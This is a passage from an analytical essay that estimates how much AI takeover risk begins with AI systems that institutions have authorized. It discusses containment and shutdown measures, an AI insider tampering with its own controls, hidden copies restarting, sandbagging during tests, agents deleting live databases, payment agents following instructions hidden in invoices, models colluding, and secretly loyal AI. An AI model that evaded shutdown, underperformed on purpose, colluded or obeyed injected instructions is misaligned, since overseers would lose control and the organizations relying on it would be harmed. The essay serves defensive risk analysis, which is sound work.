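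Some insiders will get through no matter what anyone proves, so it matters whether people can stop them and recover. Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which halts the AI by cutting off the infrastructure it depends on, and neutralization, which removes the threat before anyone reconnects that infrastructure. Without neutralization, hidden copies of the AI might restart once the networks return.

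He would handle accidents and adversaries differently. If AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers can separate them until somebody finds the fault. US stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, which halted trading four times in March 2020 after prices fell sharply. Against an AI that is working to keep control, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, which people reverse only after verifying that the threat has gone. These could run from isolating one system to closing cloud regions to shutting down the power grid. Shutting down the grid would itself be a catastrophe, so he reserves it for cases where the alternative is worse.

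An insider complicates this plan because it may be operating the controls meant to stop it. Gruetzemacher's designs partly address this. A circuit breaker should disconnect the system if anyone tampers with the breaker. Large power plants should have a physical shutdown that no software can override, and restarting them should require two people.

Preparation also makes people more willing to act on weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned agent could cost a bank $1 billion, and that cutting off an aligned agent would cost $50 million in lost business. The bank should then cut off an agent once the chance that it is misaligned exceeds 5%. If staff have practiced processing payments by hand and the interruption would cost only $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument for whole countries. Leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown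 if they know that food, medicine and backup power will last through it, and an AI that expects them to order one has more reason not to act against them.

Gruetzemacher deliberately left detecting and confirming incidents out of his framework. Those steps are most of the difficulty when an AI gains power by appointment. He includes a similar case, "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI over several years, lose their skills and let oversight lapse. He classes it as an accident and generally recommends circuit breakers for accidents, but slow capture may involve no sudden event to trip one. Keeping enough people who can still do the work seems to be better protection. The framework also barely covers how countries would coordinate, although an AI with copies abroad could survive a shutdown at home.

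### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from a large exercise in which testers gave a capable model an ordinary job in a simulated laboratory, bank or ministry, and measured how often it gained real influence over a second institution with realistic defenses. They could vary whether the second institution used the same model, a rival's model or no AI. If the model seldom succeeded in any version, that would support Buterin's view. If it usually succeeded, but only when the second institution ran the same model, governments should prioritize using different models across institutions. If it succeeded even against an institution without AI, Kokotajlo's pessimism would look justified. A safe exercise would need better isolation than the 2026 tests had, and a scheming model might deliberately underperform.

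Researchers could also repeat the studies of shared errors using misconduct instead of exam questions. They could plant a harmful change in one model's work and record how often models from other companies approve it. That rate would replace the invented 50% in the invoice example. They could also give models the chance to collude with a rival company's model or report it, and count how often they choose each.

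Regulators could find out how concentrated the suppliers are by asking institutions which ones they use. Banks in the European Union have had to keep a register of their technology suppliers since January 2025. A similar register for ministries and power companies could list which AI model runs where and which permissions it uses without human approval. Each institution could then switch off its main AI for a day and publish how much of its work continued.

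## Estimates of how much takeover risk lies inside organizations

A government choosing between air filters and audits of AI laboratories would want to know where a takeover is likely to begin. Let I be the risk, in percentage points, of a takeover that begins with an AI some institution has authorized. Let O be the risk of one that begins with any other AI, such as a stolen or downloaded model. Sorting takeovers by where they begin keeps the two categories from overlapping. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would count toward I because OpenAI was running the agents, even though they had to break into other organizations' systems.

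Suppose hardening the outside world removes a fraction h of the outside risk and a fraction g of the inside risk. The risk that remains is

(1 − h)O + (1 − g)I

The fraction g is above zero if an insider at one institution still has to break into others, and close to zero if the same model already works in all of them. In the table, total risk is 10 points and hardening removes half the outside risk (h = 0.5). All of these numbers are illustrative.

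| Inside risk (I) | Outside risk (O) | Risk left if g = 0 | Risk left if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 5.4 |

In the top row, raising g from 0 to 0.3 lowers the remaining risk by 1.8 points. Keeping g at 0 and moving four points of risk from inside to outside lowers it by 2, so g matters about as much as the split. Someone who is sure that most of the risk is inside could still favor hardening, because it removes 3.8 of the 10 points when g is 0.3, compared with 2 when g is 0.

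If T is the total risk, the same formula can also be written as

(1 − h)T + (h − g)I

In this form, the split matters only to the extent that h and g differ. If hardening worked equally well against both kinds of AI, with g also at 0.5, 5 points would remain whatever the split. If g were 0, each point of risk that turned out to be inside rather than outside would add half a point to what remains. Learning g may therefore make disagreements about the split less important.

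Some defenses, such as a surveillance system that a misaligned AI takes over, could make g negative. If g were −0.1 in the top row, 8.6 points would remain, more than if the system had no effect on insiders.

### Surveys and forecasts

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much takeover risk comes from inside organizations and how much from outside. Surveys usually ask how likely a catastrophe is or what kind people expect, and most kinds could begin inside or outside an organization.

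The most detailed survey of scenarios is now old. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The results came out in 2021. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had happened:

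- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- Humans fight a war that AI has made possible or worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". Clarke and his colleagues also added up each person's answers for the first three scenarios, which involve misaligned AI, and the median total was 50%.

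The scenarios don't separate threats inside organizations from threats outside them, so the 50% isn't an estimate of the inside share. In the first scenario, the hostile AI might be in use by its maker or by a thief. Misuse could begin with a criminal's downloaded model or an official's government account. Respondents disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one gave a probability of 70% or more. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They answered two years before ChatGPT's release, when hardly any company had AI agents.

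Newer surveys haven't filled the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. It also finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety are the least concerned about catastrophe, so any future estimate of the split might depend heavily on which experts are surveyed.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025–2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so experts chose even the leading risk only about twice as often as chance would predict. The question was also about harm in general, so the results don't separate cyberattacks by an organization's trusted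 AI from those by an outsider's.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers about the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models gave a median of 10%, and their answers varied much less.

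Kauk also asked the models for the most likely cause, and 88% of their answers named "rogue AI", meaning AI that people can't control. That category would cover both a deceptive AI inside its developer's lab and one running on servers it had broken into. Another category, organizational failure, includes both accidents at AI developers and theft of their models. The answers are weak evidence. Kauk thinks they probably reflect the models' training data, and 18% of the explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters.

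### Assessments of AI companies

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that its predecessor, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, predicted that internal systems would pose the highest risk of loss of control. It also reports that this year's first real incidents of "bounded" loss of control, the middle of three grades of severity, all began in internal deployment.

That supports the prediction, but the count depends partly on how incidents are defined. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to shut down a hospital, officials will probably record it as a cyberattack, because the model did what its user wanted. AI companies also keep logs of their agents' actions and have begun to disclose what they find. Somebody running an open model at home has no duty to do either, and may not notice if the model does something unintended.

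METR's study of agents inside four AI companies doesn't show how much takeover risk lies inside organizations rather than outside them, because it covers only agents inside the companies and gives no probability of takeover. METR expected that within months, agents could make a rogue deployment substantially more robust against security measures. Companies could leave the study without an announcement, and METR sometimes withheld unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

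In an earlier risk report, Anthropic listed eight pathways to harm from a misaligned model. Most involve Anthropic's own work, such as deliberately weak safety research, hidden flaws in code and poisoned training data for later models. The last two are sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments. In nearly every case, the AI would start from access that somebody had given it, so the list helps identify what belongs in I, though it doesn't measure how large I is.

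Anthropic has since raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These ratings can't go into the formula because one reader may take "low" to mean one chance in a thousand and another may take it to mean one in twenty.

Even numerical ratings might not add up to I. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies consider how much risk internal use adds to the risk from publicly available AI. This comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether to use a new model, but if public models were already dangerous, the company could truthfully report a small addition while running a very dangerous system.

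### Why breach statistics transfer poorly

Computer security has data on human insiders and outsiders. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 data breaches, mostly from November 2024 through October 2025. Outsiders were responsible for 88% and insiders for 12%, down from 18% a year earlier. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports an insider share of 44% in public administration and 1% in retail. The public administration share is high partly because government offices send so much correspondence to the wrong people.

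Verizon's breach figures do not imply that about an eighth of takeover risk is inside organizations, because a breach is a very different kind of event from a takeover. Verizon counts only confirmed disclosures of data to someone unauthorized, so its figures would exclude the incidents at Replit and PocketOS, where agents deleted live databases but nobody stole anything. It also counts a leaked mailing list the same as a leaked weapons design, whereas takeover risk lies almost entirely in the rarest and worst events. Verizon notes that a malicious employee can sometimes do more damage than an outside attacker.

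Most insider breaches seem to have been unintentional. Errors made up 8% of all breaches and misuse of privileges 3%, so the share due to disloyal staff is much smaller than 12%. AI agents are hard to place in either group, since many of their worst incidents involved neither an honest mistake nor a wish to harm the employer.

Verizon attributes the high outside share to every organization having more people outside it than inside. AI agents could greatly increase the number of insiders. Suppose a company adds nine agents for every employee, and each agent causes breaches as often as an employee does. For every 100 breaches the company had before, insiders would now cause 120 instead of 12, and outsiders would still cause 88. The inside share would rise from 12% to about 58%, even if agents were as trustworthy as employees.

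*Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* explains why a company's usual defenses may not cope with AI agents, which may need an engineer's access and still be as numerous as users. A company like Facebook protects itself from its users with fixed, automatic rules. For example, the software won't show a user a stranger's private messages, whatever he types into a post. Engineers need much wider access, so the company relies on people to review their code and approve sensitive commands. This is practical because a company has far fewer engineers than users, and an engineer who keeps testing the limits may lose his job or go to prison.

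A reader replying to that post objected that companies already split access among their human programmers, even though this slows everyone down, and could do the same with agents. Another pointed out that a firm with 100 developers can fire one bad one and lose 1% of its workforce, but a firm running 100 copies of a bad agent has to fix them all. Both are probably right. Narrow permissions would limit what each agent could do, but wouldn't make the agents' failures mostly independent, as employees' failures are.

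The boundary between insiders and outsiders is also less clear for AI. Verizon classifies a breach by who carried it out, so a hacker who logs in with a clerk's stolen password counts as an outsider. But if the hacker hides instructions in an invoice and the company's AI payment agent follows them, an outsider has caused the harm and an insider has carried it out with its own valid login. A future report on AI breaches would need a rule for classifying such cases, and that rule could greatly change the share of breaches attributed to insiders.

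### What counts as a takeover

The share also depends on which outcomes people include. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on "AI-enabled coups" for the research organization Forethought. They argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that does their work could remove this check.

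One of their scenarios involves secret loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few employees, could train a model to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. The model could pass this loyalty on to the successors it helped build. If the government then bought those successors for its armed forces, that person might be able to take over without persuading any generals to help.

The AI in this story has authorized access throughout, and it is misaligned from the government's point of view because it doesn't do what its deployer intends. But it obeys a human, who ends up with the power, so under a strict definition this is a coup rather than an AI takeover. The institution would need many of the same protections against either, since a test that reveals hidden goals is useful whether a person planted them or training produced them by accident.

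In "Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without any plot to take it. They argue that institutions serve people partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to make and share them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore voters who pay little tax. Those voters then have less power to stop companies from replacing more workers, so their economic and political losses reinforce each other.

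Every AI in that story could be properly authorized and follow its instructions, and humans could still permanently lose power. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "passively ceding control" in its definition of loss of control, alongside AI that actively undermines human control. The question that Kauk reused also seems to cover this outcome, since it is about permanent disempowerment and doesn't require a hostile act.

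The two illustrative splits show how much this can matter if we add 3 points of risk for secretly loyal AI and 5 for gradual disempowerment, all of it inside organizations.

| Outcomes included | Inside share if I = 6 and O = 4 | Inside share if I = 2 and O = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 60% | 20% |
| The above, and secretly loyal AI | 69% | 38% |
| Both of the above, and gradual disempowerment | 78% | 56% |

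In the last column, the inside share rises from 20% to 56% with no new information about AI. Two people could quote these different figures and still agree completely about what is likely to happen.

Air filters and secure software would do little about the added risks, though keeping police forces under separate local control, as Buterin wants, might make a coup harder. If hardening does nothing about these risks, it prevents as much harm as before but a smaller share of the total. In the last column with g = 0.3, it still removes 4.6 points of risk, which is 46% of the original 10 points but about 26% of the 18 points with the new outcomes included.

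### The next dollar

The size of a risk is therefore a poor guide to where to spend more money, because a funder also needs to know how much of the risk the money would remove. Suppose again that inside risk is 6 points and outside risk is 4, and that spending $10 million on auditing AI laboratories would remove 1% of the inside risk, or 0.06 points. If spending the same amount on outside defenses would remove 2% of the outside risk and 0.5% of the inside risk, a total of 0.11 points, the outside defenses would be the better purchase even though most of the risk is inside. If the audits would instead remove 3% of the inside risk, or 0.18 points, they would be the better purchase.

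These returns change as spending grows. Inside an institution, the early steps are often easy. The furniture maker can give its agent separate credentials and a spending limit in an afternoon, but an AI company that wanted people to understand every change to its training code might have to slow its research drastically. Air filtering, by contrast, may need a large budget before it achieves much, because most of the benefit in Buterin's example came from covering the last buildings and people.

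The choice between inside and outside defenses also depends on who is spending the money. A city council can put filters in its schools, but it can't change what OpenAI's agents are allowed to do. OpenAI can change that quickly, and the main drawback would be slower work. A legislature could require better controls at little cost to its own budget. Many of the people arguing over inside and outside defenses are therefore not dividing a shared budget.

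Outside defenses also have benefits unrelated to takeover. Cleaner air reduces ordinary flu, and secure software helps against ransomware, which Verizon found in 48% of breaches. A city might reasonably buy both even if it thought all the takeover risk was inside organizations. Audits and permission limits have everyday benefits too, such as catching an agent that pays false invoices, but these go mostly to the company that uses the agent.

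The split may also change before the defenses are ready. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a recent OpenAI figure of 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. If other institutions start using agents as heavily, inside risk (I) could grow quickly, while better open models would increase outside risk (O). A city that needs six years to refit its ventilation should therefore plan for the risks it expects in 2032, when the AI systems inside its offices may account for more of the total.
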